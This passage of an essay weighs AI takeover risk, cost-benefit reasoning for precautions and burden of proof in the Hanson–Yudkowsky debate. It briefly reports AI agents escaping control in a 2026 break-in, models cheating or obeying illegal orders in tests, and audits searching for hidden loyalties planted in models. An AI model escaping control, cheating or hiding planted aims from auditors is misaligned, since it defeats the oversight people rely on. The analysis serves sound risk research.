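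A commenter on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that superintelligence can't be the reason an AI's owners failed to notice its early growth, because the AI wasn't yet superintelligent. The objection also applies to human plotters, since a company's leaders couldn't use the robot army they would have at the end to get past the auditors at the beginning. Another commenter replies that in 2023 developers had no good way to measure which abilities were dangerous and no automatic cut-off during training. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is better evidence for that reply than anything available at the time, since the agents involved got out of control without being superintelligent.

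### Believing it and preparing for it

Someone can think an event is unlikely and still guard against it, as people do when they insure a house that probably won't burn down. A commenter on *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, apparently Hanson, repeats his estimate that the chance of a sudden AI takeover is under 1% and adds that even a 1% risk is serious.

Let *p* be the chance of a takeover, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the share of the risk that a precaution removes, and *C* what the precaution costs. It is worth paying for when

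*p* > *C*/(*rL*).

In an invented example, a seizure of power would cause a loss of 100 units. If auditing the strongest models costs 0.02 units and removes a tenth of the risk, it is worthwhile when the probability of a seizure is above 0.2%. If a long halt to AI development costs 3 units and removes half the risk, it is worthwhile only above 6%. Someone who puts the probability at 1% and someone who puts it at 10% should therefore both want the audits and disagree only about the halt. Much of the argument over probabilities doesn't affect the case for the cheapest measures.

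The formula is useless if *L* is infinite, because then any probability above zero justifies any precaution. Hanson accused worriers of reasoning this way in 2023. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies that worriers commonly put the risk at 5% or more, which is not tiny. An infinite *L* would also support opposite conclusions, since a tiny chance that a halt would lead to permanent tyranny would be an equally good reason never to halt.

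Some precautions create the danger they are supposed to prevent. Suppose a world authority cuts the risk of a takeover from 10% to 2%, but has a 10% chance of becoming an equally bad tyranny itself. The total risk rises to about 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly think that keeping AI in a few trusted hands would concentrate power and leave society more fragile. They prefer to make society better at absorbing shocks and to fund more research. People who propose a merger of the AI companies or a first strike on other people's chips therefore have to show both that the risk is real and that their plan adds less risk than it removes.

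Planning for being wrong takes very little effort. In the comments on *Singletons rule ok*, Yudkowsky pressed Hanson on what he would do if one AI project could leap ahead of everyone else. Hanson said that if he knew he was in a total war, he would fight. Yudkowsky thought the better question was how to keep such a leap from causing a total war, and that people should work out the answer before they need it. It is reasonable to ask sceptics for such a plan, and believers should be able to say which powers they would give back if the danger turned out to be small.

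### What the other side has to show

The claim that power will stay dispersed is also a forecast, and people who make it need to give reasons. Nobody has ever ruled the whole world, which is good initial evidence that nobody will. History is weaker evidence that power will stay dispersed within a single state, because coups have often succeeded outside robust democracies.

It is easy to doubt that any one plot to seize power would succeed, because a single obstacle can stop it, such as an employee who talks or a rival who catches up in time. But power stays dispersed only if every plot fails. If the chance of a successful takeover is 1% a year, the chance of at least one in fifty years is about 40%. A sceptic who thinks each attempt is unlikely to work still has to say how many attempts there will be, and whether the obstacles will last as AI improves.

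Hanson seems to have accepted that his side had a case to prove. In a grant document published by Open Philanthropy, he proposed to spend three years analysing a *multipolar* scenario, in which many parties hold power and AI comes from a fairly steady accumulation of software. Yudkowsky had tried to meet his own burden of proof with *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). The key issue, according to its abstract in *New report*, is how much is gained by reinvesting thinking in making better minds. Cunningham and colleagues later tried to measure something close to this.

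The evidence that would meet each side's burden is fairly easy to describe.

| Claim | What would support it | Evidence up to October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI research will turn a small lead into a large one | Progress keeps speeding up while staff and chips stay fixed | Leans slightly against, and depends heavily on one uncertain estimate |
| One project can keep its lead | The gap between companies' best private models grows | Public gaps are a few months, and outsiders can't see the private ones |
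| AI can replace people who would refuse an order | Models obey illegal orders in realistic tests, and armies run on few people | Models cheated more readily than people in a simple experiment, but armies still need many people |
| Rivals will copy the leader in time | Followers match abilities that the leader has kept secret, before it can use them | Good for released models, thin for secret ones |
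| Safeguards will stop insiders | Auditors reliably find hidden loyalties that other people have planted | Three of four teams found a simpler hidden aim, and the team without inside access failed |

A few companies and governments hold much of the missing evidence, such as records of who can use the strongest private models without monitoring. Courts sometimes place the burden of proof on the party that has the facts, because the other party can't get them. By that rule, a company that claims nobody inside it could misuse its best model should have to show independent auditors its records of who has used the model.
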